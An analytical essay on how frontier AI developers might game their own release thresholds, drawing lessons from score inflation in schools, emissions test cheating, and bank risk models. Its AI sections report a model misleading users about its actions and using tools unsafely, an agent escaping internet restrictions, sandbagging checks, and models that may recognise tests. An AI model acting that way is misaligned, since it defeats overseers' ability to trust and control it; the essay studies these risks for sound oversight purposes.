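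Under the old condition, reaching a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had reason not to declare that a model had reached it. Williams and Freund think the company was unlikely ever to have paused, and they prefer an openly weaker policy to a commitment it would not follow. Removing the pause reduces the incentive to deny that a model is dangerous. But they acknowledge that it also makes a release with unacceptable risk more likely, because admitting such a risk in a report would attract less attention than breaking a promise.

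In place of the pause, Anthropic promises regular reports on overall risk and a public list of safety goals. It sets these goals and grades its own progress, and it must get outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April 2 and July 8, so anyone judging a release from those months first has to check which version applied.

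### Exceptions for a reckless rival

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. Here too, the wording of the conditions could make release easier, but OpenAI published the exception in advance, so it would not need to change the text quietly to use it.

The reasoning behind such exceptions is that a company adds less risk when a similar danger is already in the world, but these additions can accumulate across companies. Suppose five companies each have a model that would have a 1% chance of causing a disaster if released without safeguards. After one company releases its model this way, each of the other four might reasonably call its own 1% a small addition. If all four follow and the risks are independent, the total rises from 1% to about 5%.

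Developers can also widen the exceptions to their own conditions. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version extended the exception to cases where any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Relying on that exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, even when it was not.

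OpenAI's clause is best understood as advance notice that the company may revise its release conditions. OpenAI would be gaming those conditions if it used the clause without good evidence about the rival's safeguards, which outsiders often cannot inspect. Its best-known decisions of 2026 moved toward more caution.

### Thin evidence for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with ASL-3 safeguards. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi thought that Anthropic had reached the right answer but that its process was "breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

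Some of the evidence was weak by Anthropic's own account. On a test of whether Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions strategically, Anthropic had not brought out the model's full ability, which undermined its confidence in the result, and it had no substitute for the test. On another test, which required pursuing a hidden harmful task, Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor in two of three conditions. Anthropic was confident that these low scores were real, but thezvi complains that it did not explain why it was confident. A low score on a test of dangerous ability is good news, so it deserves as much scrutiny as a high score on a benchmark used to market the model.

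Anthropic also checked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. An older Claude model graded 1,000 transcripts from Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious cases. They found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6. The transcripts came from the final model, two partly trained versions and one version trained only to be helpful. If the final model supplied a quarter of them, it could still sandbag explicitly in about 1% of its runs without any case appearing in the sample. Anthropic conceded that such an assessment could easily miss subtler sandbagging that the model never put into words.

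Outside testing added little. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version of the model, and thezvi doubts that was enough time for more than limited automated tests. Later training could also have changed the model's behavior in either direction before customers received it.

Anthropic explains evidence of this kind by saying that the science of evaluation has fallen behind the models. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing the tests does not prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies end, more powerful models are available.

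Anthropic could have gamed its release conditions through its choice of evidence, but little suggests that it did. It disclosed most of the weaknesses that thezvi criticizes, which a company hiding bad evidence would be unlikely to do. The more serious concern is what happens when test results are no longer clear. Anthropic says that when it was in doubt about a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution. That works only while the safeguards are not too burdensome. If caution meant not releasing the model, the same uncertainty would leave the decision to the judgment of a company with a strong interest in the outcome.

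### A withheld model and three pauses

OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer holding back a finished model because of its test results. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It misled users about its actions and sometimes used external tools and services when this might be unsafe. According to thezvi, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision a normal part of business because the model would not have been good for users.

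The obvious way for OpenAI to get a pass would have been to test more checkpoints until one did well enough. It could also have released the model on the strength of its other abilities. Instead it announced the bad result, so restraint is the explanation that fits best. It is less clear that a stated pass condition forced the decision not to release the model, because Jain compared it with its predecessor and cited no published limit. A rule against getting worse would have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but it would allow any level of misbehavior that an earlier model had already shown.

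OpenAI also gave up relatively little by making this decision. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and customers would probably dislike an agent that misreports its work, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons for the decision. Withholding a model that customers loved but that failed a test for a rare danger they would never notice would be stronger evidence of restraint.

In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It also suspended many tasks in which models could run code or reach the internet. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays. New monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered.

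OpenAI said it paused because of the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The 2025 Preparedness Framework called for a halt to training at that level. OpenAI applied its strictest controls once it judged that Astra might be Critical, though it could have exploited the wording by insisting that preliminary evidence was not enough. This is the best example on record of an explicit condition influencing an expensive decision, but the attack might have led to a pause even without a written threshold.

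The third pause came in September, after an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and consulted a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, a group that did not include GPT-6.1 Astra. The pause was a response to an incident, though it too looks like restraint. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objects that OpenAI treats training as something that must happen and then tries to minimize the incidents. He would expect the company to guarantee beforehand that its models will not interfere with other people's systems. Under that condition, OpenAI would have to wait until it could give the guarantee, however long that took.

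### Gaming that would leave no public trace

These cases cover only a few decisions, mostly from two companies and a single year, and much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have reason to publicize restraint. An openly announced revision is also far easier to find than a decision to interpret a threshold leniently, so the public record probably makes developers look more candid than they are.

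Quietly choosing a checkpoint would be the hardest to detect. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private versions because Meta tested them on another organization's website. When a company runs its own release test, outsiders cannot count its attempts, and they would see no rewritten policy, missing document or delayed product. The absence of a proven case is therefore almost no evidence of whether such selection occurs in one release in a hundred or in most.

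## Field studies of schools and hospitals under published targets

Schools leave far more evidence of gaming than AI companies do. When an American school district attaches rewards or penalties to an exam, thousands of pupils take it every year, and researchers can give the same pupils a second exam with no rewards or penalties. Pupils who have learned more mathematics should do better on both. If scores rise mainly on the first exam, much of the rise is probably score inflation, meaning higher scores without a matching gain in knowledge.

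### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, made this comparison in a large, poor urban district. The district used a commercial multiple-choice exam (Test C) until 1986, then switched to a similar one (Test B). In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

The scores are in grade equivalents, which express performance in school years and months. A score of 3.7 is what a typical American pupil gets in the seventh month of third grade, about when this district tested.

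| Year and test | Mathematics score of the median school |
|---|---|
| 1986, Test C in its last official year | 4.25 |
| 1987, Test B in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990, Test B in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990, Test C again, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

On the old test, the schools were four months behind where they had been in 1986, although the official results alone suggested a bad year in 1987 followed by a recovery. The comparison with Test B is worse, because Test B used more recent and harder national norms. On comparable norms, the median school scored about six months lower on Test C than on Test B. About 750 pupils took both tests, and their median mathematics score was at the 67th national percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C.

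Pupils may not try hard on an exam that doesn't count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with new questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official exam. The results were within two percentile points of the official ones. Practice on the first exam could have hidden some loss of effort, but low motivation probably doesn't explain a gap of 16 points.

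The parallel form was in effect a held-out test, and its results matched the inflated score. Pupils had apparently learned to handle Test B's style of question, not just particular questions. The researchers also wrote an exam with the same content as Test B but with some open-ended questions, and used results from two other districts to adjust for its greater difficulty. Pupils scored 15 percentile points lower on it in mathematics. An AI developer that uses the same generator for its practice and held-out tasks could be falsely reassured in the same way.

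The evidence for reading is mixed. Pupils scored seven percentile points lower on the new exam than on Test B, but pupils who took both Test B and Test C reached the same grade equivalent on each. There was also little gain that could have been inflated, because reading scores on Test B had risen by only a month since 1987.

The schools with the highest scores deserved the most suspicion. One school's median on Test B was 8.4, roughly what a typical eighth-grader would score on the same third-grade exam, while no school exceeded 5.1 on Test C. Part of this gap exists because Test B's scale is stretched at the top. Even so, five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C, and one scored more than three years lower.

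*Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that much of the case for score inflation rests on this one study, which doesn't name its district or tests. The objection is fair, since nobody can repeat the study. But districts would not take part openly, and one withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified. A more basic limitation is that the study had no comparison district without high stakes, so it shows that the official scores were misleading but can't show whether the pressure made pupils learn more or less.

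### The Texas gains

In the 1990s, pupils in Texas had to pass a state exam to finish high school, and the results affected how schools judged, and sometimes paid, their teachers. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton et al., 2000) compared these gains with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of pupils across the country and has no consequences for their schools.

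Gains here are in standard deviations, so that the Texas state exam and NAEP share a scale. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders in Texas gained 0.31 in reading on the state exam and 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained up to 0.49 on the state exam, while students of color gained 0.15 on NAEP. Reading scores rose nationally by about as much as the NAEP gains in Texas, so even those gains are weak evidence that the Texas system worked.

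State exam scores were also misleading about whether black pupils were catching up with white pupils. The gap between the two groups shrank considerably on the state exam but grew slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 it was about half as large on the state exam as on NAEP. Low-scoring schools may have drilled their pupils more, as other research on Texas suggests. The state exam was also too easy for some strong pupils, who could not score any higher however much they learned.

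Klein and colleagues do not claim to know why the two exams diverged, but they suspect narrow test preparation, because Texas published its questions every year and the next year's were very similar. Some schools hired contractors to help raise scores. The two exams also differ in content, so their results were unlikely to match exactly. On the other hand, Texas excluded more pupils with disabilities from NAEP over these years, which would have inflated the NAEP gains too.

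A smaller study in the same report suggests that a test under pressure can still distinguish between pupils while being a poor guide to which schools teach better. The researchers gave three other exams to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils' scores on the state mathematics exam had a correlation of 0.46 with their scores on an open-ended mathematics exam, but the correlation between school averages was only 0.02. Averages usually agree better than individual scores, and the schools' averages on the three other exams correlated with each other at 0.71 to 0.88. With only 20 schools, the true correlation between school averages for the state exam could be as high as about 0.45, and the schools were not typical of Texas. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that rankings will hold up under pressure as well as they did on ImageNet, where image classifiers kept almost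 the same order on new photographs.

### Catching teachers who cheat

Some teachers changed pupils' test answers. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* calls Chicago the first large urban district with a comprehensive accountability system. The district kept every pupil's answer to every question, and Jacob and Levitt (2003) used these records in *Rotten Apples* to look for cheating by teachers and school administrators.

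The method uses two signs of cheating. The first is a jump in a class's scores that stalls or reverses the next year, when the pupils have a different teacher. The second is an unusual pattern of answers, such as an identical block of correct answers from many pupils, or pupils who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either can happen by chance, so the method counts the classes with both signs and subtracts the number expected by chance. Among 1,000 honest classes, if 5% had each sign and the signs were unrelated, two or three would have both. If 20 out of 1,000 classes in a study had both, about 17 would need another explanation.

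Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. To find out how much cheating their method missed, they altered real answer sheets and ran the method on them. Their strictest test caught a little over a third of the cases in which they had corrected six scattered answers for half the pupils in a class. When they corrected nine answers for every pupil, it caught about 90%, but it would also have wrongly flagged nearly 40% of teachers who had achieved the same large gain honestly.

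In 1996 Chicago began to put schools with low reading scores on probation and to hold back pupils in certain grades who missed a minimum score. These penalties led to a sharp rise in cheating in classes with many weak pupils, but not in average or stronger classes. Cheating was most common in third grade, the only grade in which teachers could give the exam to their own pupils. The third-grade result is more relevant to frontier AI developers than the overall rate of cheating, because they normally test their own models.

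Cheating on this scale cannot explain why the median school in the 1991 study scored half a year too high. The cities may have differed, but most of that inflation probably came from teachers who broke no rules and prepared their pupils for the exam they knew was coming.

### Pupils near the pass mark

Chicago's rules also affected which pupils teachers had reason to focus on. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied the city's 1996 reforms and No Child Left Behind, the federal law that from 2002 judged schools by how many pupils reached a "proficient" score. After each was introduced, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest.

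A class with three pupils who score 80, 57 and 35 illustrates the incentive when the pass mark is 60. If an hour of extra teaching adds one point, three hours with the middle pupil produce another pass. Ten hours with the weakest produce none, and the strongest has already passed. If the pass mark were 40, only the weakest pupil's extra teaching could add a pass. If the district judged the school by its average score, an hour with any of them would count the same. With the pass mark at 60, a teacher trying to save the school from probation can neglect the weakest pupil without meaning to, by spending time where it raises the pass rate.

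Any single threshold creates this incentive. Suppose an AI developer may release an agent if at least nine of ten kinds of harm each occur in under 0.1% of test runs. Eight kinds already meet the limit, one occurs in 0.12% of runs, and another occurs in 3%. The developer will fix the kind at 0.12% and leave the one at 3%, which does far more damage. A rule that covers all ten would require the developer to fix both, but would also give it more reason to argue that the worst kind is outside the scope of the safety case. Neither rule rewards the developer for reducing a rate from 0.09% to 0.01%, though this would prevent eight-ninths of the remaining harm to customers.

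C-SAIL, an American research center on school standards, recommends replacing the single pass mark with an index that has as many performance levels as possible and gives more weight to growth than to current scores. Finer levels would suit AI, because access to a model could widen somewhat with each reduction in risk. A school that takes in weak pupils deserves credit for their progress, but rewarding growth would not suit AI, because a model can be safer than its predecessor and still be dangerous.

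### Real gains under pressure

Pupils can learn more even when their test scores are inflated. Texas fourth-graders gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations in mathematics on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well above the national improvement. Teachers had little reason to prepare pupils for NAEP, so the pupils had presumably learned more mathematics. The state exam exaggerated their improvement, but the NAEP gain is large by the standards of education research. For comparison, Klein and colleagues cite a gain of about 0.25 standard deviations in third-grade reading from small classes in Tennessee.

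It is unclear how much of this the state exam caused. Texas did not fully introduce its testing program until 1994, halfway through the period. Texas's advantage also did not grow as pupils got older. White pupils in Texas gained 56 points on NAEP between fourth grade in 1992 and eighth grade in 1996, against 54 nationally. Black pupils gained 50 points both in Texas and nationally, and Hispanic pupils gained slightly less in Texas than nationally.

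Another RAND team reached a much more favorable view of Texas the same year. After adjusting for pupils' backgrounds, it found that Texas tended to score higher on NAEP than other states. The two teams asked different questions, though Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes their reports as seemingly in conflict. Texas could have had better schools than most states and still have published gains that were several times too large. Similarly, a regulator who learned that a developer's test score was inflated would be wrong to conclude from this that the model had not improved at all.

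Retests in Chicago support some of the gains more directly. *Catching Cheating Teachers* reports that the district retested over 100 classrooms in spring 2002. Scores fell sharply in classes that the detection method had marked as likely cheaters. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains, as did classes chosen at random. Altered answer sheets and luck on the day of the test therefore don't explain most of the gains in classes without suspicious answers.

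This shows that a regulator can separate some real improvement from fraud without treating every large gain as suspicious. It does not rule out teaching to the test, because a retest on similar questions would reward the same narrow preparation, as the parallel form did in 1990. The middle-scoring pupils in Neal and Schanzenbach's study may also have learned a good deal. If so, the pass mark helped them, and the objection is that it did not help the pupils who needed help most.

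Together, the school studies are stronger evidence that pressure distorts scores than that it reduces learning. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory allows for distorted scores without reduced learning, since a reward can add new effort as well as divert existing effort. However, none of these studies measured everything that schools stopped teaching, and a mathematics score would not show a decline in students' knowledge of history or science.

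### Waiting times and ambulance clocks

Hospitals and ambulance services also work under thresholds, but some of their targets are closer to what patients want. For years, the English health service expected ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Nothing changes in a patient's body at exactly eight minutes, so without a target the number of calls recorded at each response time should change gradually around that point.

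Suppose an ambulance service with an eight-minute response target records 900 arrivals in the seventh minute, 1,400 in the eighth and 300 in the ninth. The target has almost certainly changed either how the service responds or how it records times. Crews may be driving faster when they are about to miss the target, which helps patients. Dispatchers may be sending ambulances to calls they can reach in time and leaving a more distant patient to wait 20 minutes. Or a clerk may be changing 8:20 to 7:55. All three could produce the same totals. An auditor could tell them apart by comparing the official times with the vehicles' location records and by checking whether the longest waits had become longer.

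Waiting lists for operations raise the same problem. To meet a six-month limit, a hospital might delay a patient with a more urgent condition who joined the list last week in order to treat someone with a minor complaint who has waited nearly six months. A convincing evaluation would compare hospitals under the target with similar hospitals elsewhere without one, before and after the target begins, and check deaths and other results that the target leaves out.

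If that evaluation found shorter waits and no harm elsewhere, it would be better news than a rise in exam scores. A shorter wait, if accurately recorded, is a benefit in itself, whereas a score is valuable only as a sign of something else. AI criteria differ in the same way. A criterion that limits how long a company takes to shut down a misbehaving agent tests a protection directly, unlike a score in a simulated workplace.

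### From classrooms to frontier models

The comparison between two tests also suits AI models well. Evaluators can put a model through the release test and a second test with a different format, authors and tools, then compare its improvement over the previous model on each. Experience with the parallel form suggests that changing the format matters more than writing new questions in the old one. Evaluators would also have to consider whether the model recognizes the second test as a test. Researchers worried that pupils would try less hard when nothing depended on the result, but a model that recognizes tests might behave well in both.

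Jacob and Levitt's statistical method for detecting cheating is harder to apply to frontier AI. They had more than 40,000 yearly classroom records, most of them apparently honest, so they could calculate how often strange results occur by chance. A handful of developers releasing a few models a year don't provide enough data for such a baseline. If one company's rate of harmful responses falls by four-fifths between two releases, nobody can say how unusual that is. But a test of a single release may produce thousands of transcripts, and evaluators could search those for signs of tampering much as Jacob and Levitt searched answer sheets.

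Inflated school scores also tend to be exposed over time, because pupils move on to other teachers, other exams and eventually jobs, which provide evidence from outside the test. Real use can expose an AI agent's common failures in the same way, since a company can count how often the agent deletes the wrong files. It will not reveal the risk of rare disasters in time. Suppose each of ten models has a 1% chance per year of causing one. If the risks are independent, there is an 82% chance that none of them does so over two years. Ten safe models would have the same record, so the companies could all go on believing in their tests.

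## Cars and banks regulated by published tests

Anyone can buy a car and measure its emissions on an ordinary road, so evidence from outside the official test is easy to get. Carmakers have also had decades to prepare for tests whose every step is public. A carmaker whose car does badly in the laboratory can build a cleaner engine. It can also, often legally, send the lightest version of the car to the test with hard tires and a full battery, or it can commit fraud by programming the car to behave differently during a test. All three lower the official emissions figure, but only the cleaner engine does much to reduce emissions on the road.

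### Software that recognized the test

Volkswagen committed fraud to pass emissions tests. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes software in certain diesel cars that detected when a car was being tested and turned the full emissions controls on only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, at up to 40 times the legal limit. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, reports that, according to the EPA, Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles.

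The affected cars went back to model year 2009. Repeating the official test would never have exposed them, nor would a new laboratory test if the software could still recognize it as a test. A language model that can tell when it is being evaluated could produce the same kind of false pass without anyone programming it to.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, measured Volkswagen's diesels in use and raised questions about how much nitrogen oxide they emitted. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, this work led the EPA and California's regulator to uncover the software. Emissions were high in both older and newer cars, which cleaned their exhaust in different ways, so a single faulty part was unlikely to be the cause.

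The EPA formally accused Volkswagen on September 18, 2015, of using software to cheat emissions tests. A week later, it told all carmakers that it would add checks for such software to its own testing, as The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reports.

### Tuning a car to the laboratory

European fuel figures show how much carmakers can lower their test results without breaking the law. A car's carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns, so researchers can compare the official laboratory figure with the fuel drivers actually use. The ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* has tracked this gap for years, and its 2018 edition covers about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The gap was 9% in 2001, according to Wheels Within Wales' *Mileage gap widens between test and true figures*, which reports on an earlier edition. It grew to around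 40% by 2016 and then stopped growing.

| New cars in the EU | 2001 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official CO2, grams per kilometer | 170 | 119 | −30% |
| Gap between road and laboratory | 9% | 39% | |
| Implied CO2 on the road, grams per kilometer | 185 | 165 | −11% |

The last row is a rough calculation from the other two. It implies that cars did improve, but that only about 20 of the 51 grams saved on paper were also saved on the road.

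Weather, traffic and impatient drivers all make a car burn more fuel on the road than in a laboratory. They can easily explain a constant gap between the two, but not one that quadruples while the test stays the same. Some of the growth may not come from manufacturers exploiting the test. For example, more drivers may be using air conditioning, which the old test left out. The 2014 edition of *From Laboratory to Road* concludes that manufacturers appeared to be using flexibilities that the rules permitted. It adds that this is not meant to incriminate them, since the old test was not designed to measure average fuel use.

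### Who gained from the gaming

Gaming of this kind can leave car buyers better off. *Who benefits when firms game corrective policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) studies carbon ratings in the EU, where carmakers had to meet emissions standards. Misleading ratings harm buyers because some choose the wrong car. But gaming the ratings is cheaper than engineering cars to emit less, and competition leads carmakers to pass on part of the saving through lower prices.

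In an invented example, a real improvement adds €500 to the cost of a car, while tuning the car for the test adds €50. If competition passes two-thirds of the €450 difference on to buyers, they pay €300 less. If the false rating also leads them to choose cars that suit them slightly worse, at an average cost of €30, they still gain €270. Reynaert and Sallee found the same pattern in simulations. In a summary of the work, they report that the harm from mistaken choices was about a tenth of the price effect over a significant range of assumptions.

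The ICCT estimated that the gap cost the average driver €400 a year in extra fuel. That figure measures the label's error rather than the buyer's loss, because most drivers would have burned the same fuel if the same car had been labelled accurately.

The result covers only buyers, and the EU did not regulate CO2 for their sake. The emissions that carmakers failed to cut affect everyone. Similarly, if a frontier AI company games a pass condition, its customers may get a cheaper or more capable agent sooner, while much of the risk falls on other people. Customer satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a company met its conditions honestly.

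Reynaert and Sallee also calculate that regulation roughly triples what a carmaker gains by gaming the test when all its rivals are honest. The carmaker avoids engineering costs that its rivals must pay. This makes honesty harder to sustain, even if every firm would prefer that nobody gamed the test.

### A new cycle and a new gap

In September 2017 the EU began to replace its old laboratory test with a more realistic one, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). The ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024) reports that, among cars registered in Germany in 2018, the gap between official and real-world CO2 values was 33% for those tested under the old procedure and 8% for those tested under the new one. An earlier ICCT estimate put the gap under the new test at about 14%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the new test was much better by either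 estimate.

The gap then began to grow again. Between 2018 and 2022 official emissions fell by about 7.3%, while the ICCT found that emissions on the road fell by only 2.3%. A gap of 8% in 2018 would therefore have become

1.08 × (1 − 0.023) / (1 − 0.073) − 1 ≈ 14%.

Carmakers undid about a quarter of the improvement in four years. The newest edition of *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, with data up to 2024, still finds a gradual increase. Auto Express, a British car magazine, puts the difference under the new test at 20%.

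In Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, a spokesperson for the European carmakers' association objects that the EU has collected data from fuel meters in cars only since 2021, too short a period to show a trend. The spokesperson adds that laboratory tests exist mainly to let customers compare vehicles. But official figures can mislead those customers, because the gap between official and road emissions varies between cars. Plug-in hybrids, which can run on either electricity or fuel, emit about five times their official figure on the road, according to the ICCT. A buyer who compares one with an ordinary petrol car on official figures could easily pick the more polluting car.

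The EU also added an on-road test in 2017. Portable equipment measures a car's nitrogen oxide emissions as it drives in ordinary traffic, and these must stay within a limit. The method that exposed Volkswagen is now a routine requirement, and software that detects laboratory conditions no longer helps. Carmakers can still tune cars for the range of temperatures and speeds that the rules allow. The on-road test also sets no limit on CO2, so it does not address the fuel gap.

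The fuel meters should be harder to game than either test. Since 2021 new cars have had to record how much fuel or electricity they use and how far they travel. According to the European Environment Agency, the European Commission must use these records to check that the official values remain representative. A carmaker can prepare for one laboratory cycle, but the only legal way to do well on every trip by every owner is to build a car that uses less fuel. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a count of harmful actions across all its real work, as long as the developer can recognize them when they happen.

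### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank that calculates its own risk is the closest match to an AI developer that supplies its own safety evidence. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, which is money from their owners that absorbs losses. Under older rules, a loan's broad category determined how much capital it needed. Newer international rules let large banks estimate the risk with their own models, once a supervisor has approved those models.

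A lower estimate of default risk saves the bank money. A bank might lend €100 for two and a half years to a company that has a 2% chance of defaulting within a year. If the bank would lose 45% of the loan in a default, the standard formula requires about €9.20 of capital. If the bank's model puts the chance of default at 1%, the requirement falls by a fifth, to about €7.40, even though the loan is no safer.

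In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used records of individual loans to study how German banks responded to the new approach. Because the banks adopted it in stages, the researchers could compare loans under the new approach with loans still under the fixed rules in the same economy.

In a 2016 version of the study, the banks' estimates of default rates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. With an error of this size, a bank that predicted ten defaults among 1,000 loans would have 15 to 20. An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* also reports that loans made under the model-based approach had higher rates of default and loss than the comparison loans, although the rules treated them as less risky and required less capital.

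A recession could have made honest forecasts look bad, but it would have affected the comparison loans too. Honest error is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Banks that gained more from underreporting did more of it, and there is no reason honest mistakes would follow a bank's financial interest. Banks also charged higher interest on the model-based loans, which suggests that the staff who set the rates knew more about the risk than the official estimates reflected.

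The same comparison could work for an AI company. If its safety case rates an agent low-risk but its security staff refuse to give the agent access to company systems, the refusal may be the better evidence. But a bank's forecast can be tested within a few years because loan defaults are common, while a forecast of rare disasters can't be tested that quickly.

Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would work better. In a 2025 review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, they point to the leverage ratio, which requires the same share of capital for every loan. A bank cannot lower that requirement by adjusting a risk estimate, but it can replace safe loans with risky ones that pay more interest and need no extra capital. This is one reason regulators tied capital to risk. A leverage ratio therefore works best as a minimum alongside the risk-based rules, where it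 limits how far a model that underestimates risk can reduce a bank's capital.

### Ratings above the model's answer

The pressure remains when expert judgment replaces a formula. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and bonds, many of them backed by mortgages, into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). They divided each CDO into slices, called tranches, which absorbed losses in a fixed order. The safest tranche could earn the top rating, AAA. Investors paid more for AAA debt, so the bank earned more if that tranche was larger. The bank also chose and paid the rating agency.

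Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared a rating agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of the agency's own model. The agency frequently made the AAA tranche larger than its model implied, by 12.1% on average.

The CDOs with the largest upward adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades than the others. An analyst may have good reason to overrule a model, such as a CDO's unusually careful manager, but if analysts had usually had such reasons, these CDOs should have done at least as well as the rest. The adjustments were also largest where the AAA tranche under the model was smallest, and the bank therefore had most to gain. Griffin and Tang could not explain the pattern by the likely legitimate reasons, and they found that the model's direct results were more accurate than the final ratings.

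A rating from a second agency offered little protection. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* examines CDOs rated by Moody's, by S&P or by both. AAA tranches rated by both agencies were more likely to default than those rated by only one. The agencies often disagreed considerably about the underlying risks, yet they typically arrived at AAA tranches of identical size. Both made adjustments outside their models in a way consistent with competition for clients. Two AI evaluators that depend on the same developer for work could likewise agree for reasons unrelated to its model's safety.

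The agency's model was less wrong than the analysts, but it could still give AAA ratings to debt that did not deserve them if it made poor assumptions about how many mortgages would fail together. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the analysts' adjustments is a team reading its agent's harmful runs and excluding some as unfair. An outsider could check whether the team's decisions ever turn a pass into a fail.

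### Publishing the Federal Reserve's stress tests

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is now running something close to an experiment in disclosure. Each year it estimates how much large banks would lose in an imagined crisis and uses the result to set part of their capital requirement. The 2026 test covered 32 banks and assumed that unemployment rises to 10% and house prices fall by about 30%. For a long time, banks knew only part of how the Fed calculated losses from such a scenario. They complained for years that the test was subjective and onerous, and the industry sued in 2024 (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*).

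In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish the equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations of its stress test models, and to invite public comment. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept the capital requirements based on the test unchanged until 2027, so that new ones could reflect those comments. On September 30 it adopted the reforms by six votes to one (Kyle Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

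The final rules largely match the proposal. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the Fed will invite comment every year on its scenarios and any material changes to its models. It will test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks and count the worse result, which makes it harder to prepare for a single shock. From 2028 it will average each bank's last two results.

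Averaging reduces the effect of luck. From one year to the next, a two-year average changes by half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years earlier. If yearly results vary independently around a constant level, the typical change is half as large as it would be without averaging, which is close to the Fed's estimate of the reduction. But averaging also delays the response to real changes in risk. A bank that suddenly takes on more risk will at first see only half of the increase in its requirement.

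Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, makes the main case for disclosure in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). She argues that secrecy leaves banks uncertain how much capital they will need and gives them no meaningful way to appeal, and that public feedback would make the models more reliable. Miran (2025), another governor, adds that the test had never faced the rigorous scrutiny that disclosure brings. This point is strong given Kupiec's evidence on how costly a secret model's errors could be.

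Barr (2025), in a dissent from the same proposals, expects banks to move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. They could also buy temporary protection that looks good in the test but could not be maintained in a real crisis. The theory of model secrecy predicts this behavior. If many banks favor the same leniently treated assets, the test could create a new danger to the financial system. Barr also worries that banks will rely on the Fed's risk models and neglect their own.

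He makes a subtler objection to the comments themselves. Banks will report the errors that raise their capital requirements and ignore those that lower them. Suppose a model has ten errors of $1 billion each, five that make the requirement too high and five that make it too low, so that the requirement is right overall. If banks point out the first five and the Fed corrects them, every correction is accurate, but the requirement ends up $5 billion too low. The same could happen to a safety test if only developers commented on its mistakes.

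The two sides also disagree about the effect on capital. The Fed says the final rules should not materially change total capital. Barr calculated in 2025 that changes to three of the models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in recent tests, which would lower requirements. The proposal relied on changes to another model to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubts the offset will last because that model uses the industry's own estimates of income and expenses. He also complains that the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

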